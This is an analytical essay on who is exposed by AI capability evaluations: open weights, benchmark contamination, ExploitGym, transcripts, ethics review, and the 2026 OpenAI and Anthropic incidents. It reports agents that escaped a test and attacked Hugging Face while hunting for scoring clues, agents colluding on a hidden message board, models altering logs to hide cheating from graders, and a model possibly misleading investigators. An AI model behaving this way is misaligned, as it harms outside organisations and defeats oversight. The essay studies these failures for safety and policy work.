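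The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time to prepare, as the waiting period does in software disclosure. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in a new closed model, defenders may have only a few months before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. They may have longer if the evaluator reports it well before the closed model's release. Nobody can predict this period precisely, because an open model may gain a particular dangerous skill before or after it catches up on general benchmarks. Unlike a vendor and a finder, who can agree to postpone publication of a software flaw, the evaluator cannot extend this period if defenders need more time.

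### Arguments for and against releasing weights

Open weights can help defenders respond to an attack. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. This also kept the attack records, and the credentials they contained, inside the company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

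Outside researchers benefit too, since they can examine an open model without asking its developer for permission. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue said after the incident that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." His company hosts open models and has an interest in their success, but the case for outside scrutiny does not depend on that. A developer's worst-case tests are more credible if other people can repeat them.

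Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, even if a later test reveals a serious danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* concludes that this irreversibility makes every precaution before release more important. Licences offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were put to military use in China although their licence prohibited it. They also point out that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it for another purpose, and may not notice.

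Releasing a model's weights can also expose people who use only closed models. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A map of who is exposed by an open release should therefore include the developers and customers of similar closed models.

As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warned against treating this as evidence of safety. They propose basing each model's degree of openness on how well its developer has demonstrated its safety. This seems more useful than a general rule for or against openness, because the benefits and risks of openness do not always come from the same model. Hugging Face needed a model good enough to read attack records, not necessarily the most capable one available. A researcher who needs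 to alter a more dangerous model might be able to do it under supervision.

A developer can refuse supervised access or choose sympathetic testers. A public release avoids that problem, but it transfers some of the risk to people who had no part in the decision. A developer who uses an exposure map should therefore record separately who gains from a release and who could be harmed by it. A benefit to defenders can justify some risk to the public, but it does not mean the public has agreed to that risk.

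### Whether the model itself is a stakeholder

Security researchers' lists of stakeholders do not include the system under test. A stakeholder is usually defined as a person, group or institution, which on an ordinary reading excludes a model. But *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* also describes a stakeholder as having values, expectations and the "potential to be harmed or helped". If a model could be harmed, that description would be a reason to include it.

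Philosophers disagree about whether any current model can be harmed, and a stakeholder analysis cannot settle the question. If models have interests, removing their refusals or withdrawing them from use might affect those interests. An evaluator who takes this possibility seriously could list the model provisionally, separately from the people and organisations known to be at risk. Listing the model need not delay an emergency shutdown. A developer that stops a run but keeps the weights, as OpenAI did, could run the model again later, whereas harm to an outsider may be permanent.

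## Evaluation data: whose interests are at stake in tests, answers and transcripts

Publishing tests of a model, like publishing its weights, can expose people who never use the model. Security research ethics treats data mainly as a privacy matter, where the people at risk are those the data describe. *The Menlo Report* advises researchers to protect records that identify people for as long as the records exist, and to destroy them after a reasonable retention period. Ethics boards can exempt some public data from review if the data identify nobody.

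Evaluation data often contain no information about people. A hacking task describes a flaw in a program, and a biology question describes a laboratory step. The harm comes from what readers can do with the data, or from a useful test being spoiled once models have trained on the data. An evaluator who checked only for personal details could therefore publish a working attack on software that millions of people use.

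### Tasks and answers

People can learn about biological weapons by reading a set of test questions about them. The answers are usually more hazardous, but the questions alone can show which steps experts consider difficult, and having them collected in one place saves an attacker some searching.

People can also use the tasks to train a more dangerous model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss as a precaution, and an attacker could do the same with published tasks if a computer can score the answers.

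Publication can also spoil the test. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which may include published tasks, their answers and discussions of both. Evaluators call this contamination. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out.

Suppose a model recalls the answers to a fraction *m* of the tasks and can solve a fraction *s* of the rest by its own ability. Then:

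**score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s***

A model that can solve 40% of unfamiliar tasks and remembers the answers to 20% of the test set would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. The evaluator sees the 52% but usually does not know what share of the answers the model remembered.

An inflated score on a test of dangerous capabilities errs on the side of caution, but it can lead a developer to restrict a model that defenders need, and it can hide real progress if an older model's score was inflated too. Training on the test can also make a model look safer than it is. If a developer trains a model to refuse the published questions, the model may score low on the test but still answer similar questions that the test left out.

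A leak of test material can harm other evaluators and everyone who relies on later scores, including governments, customers and the public. It can affect several tests because evaluators share material. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. Anthropic uses it to test its models, and it is also the main source of ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs. ExploitGym is the benchmark behind OpenAI's July incident. Publishing solutions to CyberGym could distort the scores of several developers' models on both benchmarks.

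### Defences against contamination

The most direct defence is to keep the tasks private, but then outside researchers cannot check them, so a badly written question may go unnoticed for years. Private tasks can also leak when they are used. If a model runs on its developer's computers, an outside evaluator has to send every question to those computers and trust the developer not to keep the questions or train on them.

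Some evaluators put a marker string, a unique sequence of random characters, in every file of a test. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the test. But the method depends on developers' cooperation, and it misses copies of the questions that lack the string. A model with internet access could also search for the string to find the test.

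With partial release, the evaluator publishes some tasks and holds back others of the same kind and difficulty. Other researchers can examine the published tasks. If a model does much better on the published tasks than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the published ones.

This comparison needs many tasks. If a model scores around 50% on 100 public and 100 private tasks, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 4 points. A small private set can therefore reveal severe contamination but not modest contamination, which could still change a model's rank.

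Evaluators can also use tasks that are newer than a model's training data. One of ExploitGym's browser tasks comes from a flaw reported in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff. This protection lasts only until developers train their next models, so evaluators have to keep writing new tasks.

### ExploitGym and people who run unpatched software

Tasks built on real flaws also expose people who still run the flawed software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) contains 898 such tasks. Of these, 520 concern ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 the Linux kernel. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave them feedback and access to models.

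In each task, the model receives the program's source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. The input may simply crash the program. The model has to turn it into an attack that runs the model's own commands on a separate target, and retrieve a flag as proof. The target generates the flag during the test, so a memorized answer would not help. Another model then judges from the transcript whether the attack used the intended flaw.

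Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, with a limit of two hours per task and the software's standard defences switched off.

#### Disclosure and patching

Wang and colleagues took the flaws from public sources and included only those that the software's maintainers had already fixed. They also promised to report any new flaws that the tests revealed, and to withhold the details until a patch was available or the standard 90-day disclosure period had ended.

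These precautions protect people who install updates promptly. They do less for the owner of an old phone or router that no longer receives updates, or for a company that copied an old version of a program into its own product and forgot about it. If the 90 days run out before a patch exists, publishing a new flaw would expose even people who keep their software up to date.

Some of the benchmark's tasks also add more to public knowledge than others. For some kernel flaws, a working attack was already public. Wang and colleagues reduced it to an input that only triggers the flaw, and removed details of the attack from the description. For some flaws in ordinary programs, the public record had no triggering input, so they used Claude Opus 4.6 to create one, which gives an attacker a starting point that the original report did not.

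People who have not patched their software still get some protection from its standard defences, such as placing data at unpredictable locations in memory. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with these defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Newer models would probably get past the defences more often.

Test runs can produce new hazards. Without using the intended flaw, Mythos Preview captured 69 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 90. In many of these cases, the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. The benchmark uses old versions of the software, so maintainers may have since fixed some of these flaws, but an evaluator needs to check each one against the current version before releasing the transcript.

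#### Missing solutions

ExploitGym does not have a complete solution for every task. Wang and colleagues say this helps limit contamination, but they did not measure how much remains. Their argument is weaker for the tasks from kernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards attacks on the Linux kernel, because entries include working attacks and detailed explanations.

The judge is supposed to reject an attack that merely reproduces a public one. This is easier when the transcript shows the model downloading the attack than when the model remembers it from training. In a comparison with human experts on 58 runs, one judge agreed with the experts every time and another on 56. But the experts assessed only whether the attack used the intended flaw, so the comparison is little evidence that the judges can recognize remembered attacks.

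Without solutions, evaluators also do not know which tasks are possible. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that the benchmark's authors estimate 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with the defences off. But OpenAI's models had at some point produced correct answers to 78%. One possible reason is that OpenAI's scoring did not check whether a model had used the intended flaw. The two figures may therefore measure different things, and anyone comparing OpenAI's scores with the published ones could be misled.

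Labelling the impossible tasks would make scores easier to interpret and might make models less likely to look for answers elsewhere. But the surest way to show that a task is possible is to write a working attack, which the evaluator would then have to store securely.

### How stored answers made Hugging Face a target

OpenAI's models targeted Hugging Face while searching for ExploitGym solutions. Hugging Face could have become a target even if it held none, and for some tasks a solution may not have existed.

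Public information about the scoring gave the models a reason to continue. Willison (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the benchmark is available on GitHub. After reaching the internet, some models read the ExploitGym paper and code. According to OpenAI, the code made it easy to work out the flag without carrying out the attack, and most of the models already had the correct flag.

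But the paper explained that a flag was not enough, because the judge also checked how the model had obtained it. The models often kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the flag, to try to satisfy that second check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check, so the extra attacks could not have improved the models' scores.

Other researchers need the scoring rules to judge whether a benchmark measures what it should, so hiding them all would be a poor response. An evaluator could publish the rules but keep the code that generates the flags private. Telling the model which checks apply might also have helped in this case, although a model prone to cheating may not treat that information as reliable.

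#### The evaluation data that the models took

Besides the CyberGym archive and the private rows that the models copied into public datasets, OpenAI's technical report mentions a 731 MB CyberGym file that a model downloaded from a user's account. GPT-5.6 Sol also read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models.

The archive was encrypted, so it was probably useless to anyone without the key. The copied rows are more worrying, because OpenAI does not describe them as encrypted. A developer collecting public datasets for training could have included them without knowing they were private. Since the owner cannot recall copies others have made, it is safest to stop using those rows as a test. Another evaluator could therefore lose part of a private test set because of OpenAI's containment failure.

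Evaluation data can also lose their value if a model alters them. One of OpenAI's models replaced a stored copy of a CyberGym test environment with a version it controlled, so a later test might have run on the wrong target. OpenAI found no evidence that any test did. If one had, the people relying on its score would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Benchmark creators are also exposed, because they cannot control who runs their benchmark or under what name. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes Hugging Face's 30 July correction, which said that ExploitGym's maintainers had taken no part in OpenAI's test. It also said that an unknown third party had set up the application on Modal that the models used as a base, and had labelled it CyberGym. The application had an entry point that the original CyberGym software lacks. Readers of the first reports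 could easily have blamed the wrong people.

Benchmark authors could store any solutions offline, separately from the tasks. This would protect the solutions, but it would protect the hosting company only if the model knew the solutions weren't there.

### Logs and transcripts

A transcript records what a model read, wrote and did during a run. If the model broke into a system, the transcript may contain stolen passwords, customers' records and enough detail for somebody to repeat the attack. The people whose privacy is at risk may never have heard of the evaluator.

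During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models sent commands to the company's servers through a Hugging Face dataset that was public at the time. A script on the servers uploaded the output to the same dataset, including temporary credentials and some database results. Even if an evaluator secures its own logs, then, copies that a model has put elsewhere can still expose outsiders.

#### Anthropic's decision to withhold transcripts

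When Anthropic disclosed its three incidents on 30 July, it withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations affected. It promised that within a week it would release one lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, and that it would work on releasing others when it could.

*The Menlo Report* asks researchers to document their methods, ethical reasoning, data and results, and to make them available so that others do not have to guess whether the researchers acted responsibly. But it also asks them to weigh the harms and benefits of disclosure, and accepts that the amount and form of what they release will vary.

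Anthropic's decision fits that advice if publication would have hurt the organisations. A full transcript could have shown criminals how to break into a company that had not yet repaired its systems, and Anthropic had not managed to contact one of the three organisations. The weakness is that Anthropic was deciding what to publish about its own failure. Its conclusion that the incidents were mainly operational depended partly on the models' reasoning, most of which outsiders could not read at the time.

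Affected organisations may also prefer openness, as Hugging Face's chief executive did in a request to OpenAI reported by ITPro. An evaluator could ask each organisation what it is willing to have published instead of assuming it wants secrecy. A company's permission would not be enough if the transcript also contained its customers' records.

#### Redaction and supervised access

Redaction can remove some of the danger. An evaluator can replace each password with its own label throughout, so that readers can still follow what the model did. Hiding an organisation's identity is harder, because the name of a software package or the time of an attack may be enough to identify the victim.

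Another option is to show the full records to a few outsiders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident after working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three investigators state that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

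This gave the public an account from people outside the company without publishing the underlying records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to have complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct an incident, along with staff interviews and access to the models. Anthropic was also discussing giving METR access to all its transcripts for a review. Such access would expose the affected organisations to a few more people, but far fewer than publication would.

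#### How long to keep transcripts

The advice to destroy sensitive records after a study is hard to apply to transcripts. Anthropic discovered break-ins months later only because it had kept the records.

An evaluator could keep the transcripts in restricted storage, search for signs of a break-in, and only then delete customers' records that no investigation needs. *The Menlo Report* advises researchers who keep sensitive data to continue protecting it as carefully as they did during the study. That may not be enough for transcripts, because a log that seemed harmless during the test can turn out to contain an outsider's password.

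The evaluator also needs to prevent the model from changing the records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automatic scoring. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors used. A model that succeeded could hide a break-in from the evaluator, leaving the victim to discover it alone.

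### Who is exposed by release and by secrecy

The table below is original analysis. It shows who could suffer if an evaluator releases each kind of data, and who could suffer if the evaluator keeps it secret.

| Kind of data | Who is exposed by release | Who is exposed by secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about hazardous knowledge | People whom an attacker could harm; evaluators who use the same questions | People who rely on a faulty test that nobody outside could check |
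| Answers and working attacks | People whom an attacker could harm; users of the software; evaluators whose test is spoiled | Evaluators who cannot tell which tasks are possible; companies that a model suspects of holding the answers |
| Tasks built on patched flaws | People who have not installed the patch; companies whose products contain the old code | Defenders who could have used the tasks to test their protections |
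| Newly found flaws | Everyone who uses the software, until they install a patch | The same users, if nobody tells the maintainers and an attacker finds the flaw |
| Scoring rules and code | Companies that a model attacks to satisfy a rule; people who rely on scores that a model obtained by cheating | Researchers who cannot reproduce a score; people who misinterpret it |
| Logs and transcripts | Organisations and people whose credentials or records appear in them | Outsiders who do not know that a model reached them; evaluators who could repeat the same mistake; people who have only the developer's account |

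## Who would review the map, and whether such review works

An evaluator who draws up an exposure map usually wants the test to go ahead, and may overlook people or overestimate the barriers that protect them. A reviewer with no stake in the results could catch such mistakes. To protect outsiders, the reviewer has to know how the test will run, see the plan before the test starts and have the power to stop it.

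### What each body can see and stop

The table compares the bodies that could review a map. It is original analysis.

| Body | What it can see | What it can stop | Must it act before the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | The plan that researchers submit | Human-subject research at its own institution | Often for human-subject research; usually not for a hacking test |
| Conference ethics committee | A finished paper and the authors' answers to questions | Nothing itself, but the conference's chairs can refuse to publish | No |
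| Developer's safety committee | Everything, if staff report it | The developer's own tests, if the company gives it that power | Only if the company's rules require it |
| Government institute | Its own tests and whatever developers share | Its own tests | Only if a law or an agreement requires it |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Nothing, unless a contract gives it a veto | Only if a contract requires it |
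| Regulator | Documents it can demand | Depends on the law; it can often impose fines afterwards | Usually not |

University ethics boards have the most experience approving research in advance. Their remit clearly covers uplift studies and persuasion experiments, but probably not a hacking test that a company runs on its own computers, even if the model could reach thousands of strangers. A board also needs real authority, which the committee that reviewed the Zurich experiment on Reddit lacked.

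Conference committees see a study only if researchers submit it for publication. A developer that tests a model to decide whether to release it may never write a conference paper about the test.

A developer's own committee is in the best position to stop a test because it can have full access to staff, models and logs. But it belongs to the company that wants the results, and it may become involved too late. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident.

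A government institute can have the expertise to review a developer's map. UK AISI can test models with their filters off because developers treat it as a trusted partner. In July 2026, however, UK AISI was the evaluator, and its own staff had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable. An institute therefore needs an outside reviewer for its own tests.

### Whether safety frameworks cover testing

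Developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections they will apply. A framework could require staff to complete an exposure map before a test. But a framework that focuses on release can make testing more dangerous. For example, one developer has committed to testing a version of its model that almost never refuses, and this commitment alone does not protect the people the test exposes.

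OpenAI's practice before July had a similar gap. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not extended the safeguards on its public models to all its internal evaluations. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the break-in.

For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires such monitoring during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which the model uses tools. The rule applies whether or not customers can use the model, so it covers research models that the company never plans to release. Readers can check any developer's framework for the same feature, because protections that start only at release do not protect outsiders during earlier tests.

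### What two studies of security ethics found

Computer security has had formal ethics review longer than capability evaluation has. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers from the field's four leading conferences in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers.

Of these papers, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics. Many were theoretical or proposed new designs, so some may have had little to discuss. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with about 21% of the other 1,038. Most hacking evaluations would fall into the second group.

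Authors who discussed ethics often concentrated on familiar duties. The researchers counted 257 papers that mentioned reporting flaws to the people responsible for the software and 159 whose authors weighed or reduced risks, but only 18 that discussed fairness and 11 that discussed protecting vulnerable people. These counts measure what authors reported more than what they did, because the conferences did not require an ethics discussion in 2024 and authors can leave out reasoning they did privately.

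The interviews help explain what the papers leave out. Many researchers relied on instinct and experience. Several said that ethics boards lacked the technical knowledge to assess their work, and researchers in companies sometimes had no board to ask. One described academics as overly cautious and industry as "dramatically under-cautious". Participants also found it hard to identify the people their work might affect. One pointed out that researchers who interfere with a network do not know who is using it.

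#### Inconsistency and compliance

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied security conferences' policies in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a paper for a leading security conference in November 2026. They analysed 99 calls for papers, going back to 1998, and 37 review forms. They also interviewed ten senior researchers, most of whom had chaired a conference, and ten junior ones.

Three of the four leading conferences have a research ethics committee. Reviewers flag a paper that worries them, and one or two committee members read it and question the authors. The committee then makes a recommendation, but only the conference's chairs can reject the paper. If the first reviewers are technical specialists who miss an ethical problem, the committee may never see the paper. One interviewee suggested that committees also check papers at random.

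The conferences apply different standards. One interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Half of the interviewees noted that guidelines change from year to year. Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out that the US Department of Homeland Security has archived *The Menlo Report* without replacing it, so there is no maintained common standard.

Stricter rules have had mixed effects. USENIX first made ethics sections compulsory for its 2025 symposium, and it rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly for lacking the section. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write their ethics sections. A senior researcher compared this to strict password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords.

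But more than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for the 2025 symposium than for any other conference and has since used that analysis as a starting point. Interviewees also found stakeholder analysis useful for understanding how their work fits into the world.

Both studies have limits as evidence. The interviewees had agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most researchers. Each team also included someone who helped run the system it studied. Tadayoshi Kohno had a leading role on USENIX's ethics committees for 2025 and 2026, and Ben Stock was a chair of the 2026 symposium. Most importantly, neither team measured whether review reduces harm to strangers. They could show only that people write more about ethics and that some find this helpful.

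For capability evaluations, the results are a reason to check what a map says, not just whether it exists. A reviewer could choose a few rows at random and ask the evaluator to demonstrate the precaution in each. If a row says that the model cannot send email, the evaluator would try to send one from inside the test environment. This could reveal an open connection even if a language model had written a convincing row saying it was closed.

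#### Review before the research

The conference committees usually act after the research is finished, when they can no longer protect the people it affected. Many of the researchers Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed wanted a body that could advise them while they were designing a study, but nobody knew who would staff or fund it.

Hantke and colleagues asked interviewees about a single ethics board for all four conferences. Interviewees rated the idea 4 out of 5 on average, but the researchers had told them to ignore feasibility. At least four senior interviewees thought ethics committees lacked the capacity to give early advice. Two recalled a consultation service that had closed because few people used it. One explanation was that the authors who most need advice may not have thought about ethics at all.

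The same problem would affect voluntary review of capability evaluations. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the models were offline, so they had no obvious reason to seek advice about strangers on the internet. A compulsory network check would have been required whatever they believed.

### Why reviewers can agree on the map and still disagree about the test

Reviewers can accept every row of a map and still reach different decisions. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) explores why by comparing two ways of reasoning about dilemmas in security research. The dilemmas are modeled on the classic trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several.

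A consequentialist judges a decision by its results, for example by asking whether the benefits outweigh the harms. A deontologist starts from duties and rights, such as a person's right to privacy or to decide whether to take part. The two can disagree even when they accept the same facts, because to a deontologist a large public benefit does not make up for violating one person's rights.

One scenario concerns what a conference committee should do with a paper based on ethically questionable research. Suppose a model leaves a hacking test and breaks into a real company. The evaluator wants to publish the transcript, which records how the model got past defences that no simulation had reproduced. The reviewers agree on who is exposed: the company, its customers, and other organisations with the same defences.

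A consequentialist reviewer might approve publishing the transcript, because the break-in has already happened, the company has repaired its systems, and defenders elsewhere could learn from it. But the reviewer would have to consider future tests too, because evaluators who can publish the results of a break-in have less reason to prevent one.

A deontological reviewer might refuse to let the transcript be published, however useful it is, because the company never agreed to take part and publication would use the company for research a second time. The company's permission could change that answer. The reviewer might also insist on telling the company's customers what happened because they have a right to know, even if the news would upset them and they could do nothing about it.

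Security researchers disagree about whether to publish papers with serious ethical problems. Some of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees would reject any such paper, while others would publish it as a lesson if publication did no further harm. Most of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees favoured rejection, even for very important results. Conferences have sometimes published such papers with a statement of concern on the first page, but copies that authors post elsewhere often lack it.

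Approving a test in advance is also difficult because the harm is only a possibility. A rule against any chance of entering a stranger's computer would forbid almost every hacking test by a capable agent, since containment can always fail. Weighing expected results could permit too much, because the benefits of a test that could help protect millions of people might appear to justify almost any risk to a few outsiders.

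A reviewer could combine the two approaches by first requiring the evaluator to close every path to outsiders that the measurement does not need, then weighing the remaining risk against the benefits. This would stop an evaluator from using a large public benefit to excuse skipping an easy precaution, though it would not settle every dispute.

### Whether review would hold back useful research

Ethics rules bind researchers but not criminals. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* notes that attackers adapt to what researchers publish. If review discourages people from studying attacks, defenders may learn about new techniques only when criminals use them. Similarly, evaluators who test an AI model cautiously may underestimate what it can do for attackers who later use it without restraint.

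Ethical concerns do stop some research. One researcher who spoke to Sri Ramulu and colleagues wanted to reproduce sophisticated attacks but did not know how to do so ethically on a university network. Others had questions about the internet that they wanted to answer but thought unethical to investigate. Such cases are hard to count because abandoned studies do not appear in the literature.

Review can also cause delays. One interviewee described waiting about three months for an ethics board's reply. An evaluator testing a model shortly before release could not wait that long, and a developer might respond to such delays by testing less.

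The 2026 incidents weaken this objection. Criminals' freedom to attack anyone is a good reason to study their methods, but it does not show that researchers need to practise on strangers. If a reviewer had prevented the break-ins, the evaluators would have lost no useful results.

Second, a lack of precautions held back research too. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company described the cost and delays as significant. UK AISI also paused its highest-risk hacking tests. A short review beforehand would probably have disrupted both organisations much less, provided it found the problem.

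The objection is stronger when a test needs contact with the outside world to be realistic. Reviewers can limit the burden by matching the depth of review to how much the model can access. A test in a closed environment might need only proof that the environment is closed, while a test with live internet access would need a full map and approval from someone outside the team.

### What followed the 2026 incidents

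The incidents led to outside investigations, new rules at the organisations involved and inquiries by public authorities. These all came after the harm, but they show how much an outsider can learn about a test and what might make evaluators prepare better for the next one.

#### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues to examine its models' behaviour. They received over a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a hidden message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

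They also concluded that the agents were looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored, more than for ready-made answers. The agents were trying to find records of other runs of the same benchmark. This adds anyone who stores transcripts of earlier tests to the exposure map, even if they hold no solutions.

The terms of the investigation let OpenAI remove any information that was not already public, apart from the terms themselves. The work concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a limit that OpenAI had set, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It excluded OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned remedies. The investigators could therefore explain much about why the agents attacked, but they did not assess how well OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, which someone reviewing an exposure map would also need to know.

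The amount of material also made the review difficult, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They checked samples by hand and found errors, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. A future investigation could reduce this risk by using a model from another developer.

The Decoder reported that METR would also like future investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. In a comment on an online copy of the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader compared OpenAI's terms unfavourably with the access of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US. The reader suggested that legislation might have to require AI companies to accept such investigations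 after serious incidents.

#### Changes at OpenAI and the UK institute

OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. During the June alert, the staff on call let the run continue.

The rule helps only after a monitor has raised an alarm. It does not require anyone to ask, before a test, which outsiders a model could reach. OpenAI has also continued to review its own response. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked OpenAI's main findings and helped identify changes to its policies.

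UK AISI's changes come closer to advance review. Its staff now have to justify internet access. They also check that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route, which removes one reason for models to try other routes. The institute also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR, though that review would again come only after the event.

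#### Inquiries in the United States

Public authorities can demand documents that an invited investigator can only request. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details about the incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

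A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A court could decide who is liable when a model breaks into a system during a test, which would give developers a financial reason to take outsiders into account.

#### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

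The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said its requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. An exposure map would help a developer answer that question, because it records what could happen if a model broke out.

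Whether the AI Act covers these tests is disputed. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that a developer had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test.

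An unnamed Commission official interpreted the law differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce it during testing. But the law would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Even if the Commission is right, this interpretation gives outsiders limited protection. The law would apply only after a model had reached somebody, and a victim with no connection to the EU market might not count. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules also may not cover the internal research model that did most of the damage.

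On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the Commission as saying that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission wants to know, among other things, whether the break-ins affected organisations based in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds a violation.

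Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. This argument matters more for exposure maps than the one about escape, because if the Commission adopts it and the courts agree, a developer would have to show that it had considered a test's dangers before running it. A dated map, with evidence that somebody had checked the precautions, would be one way to do so.
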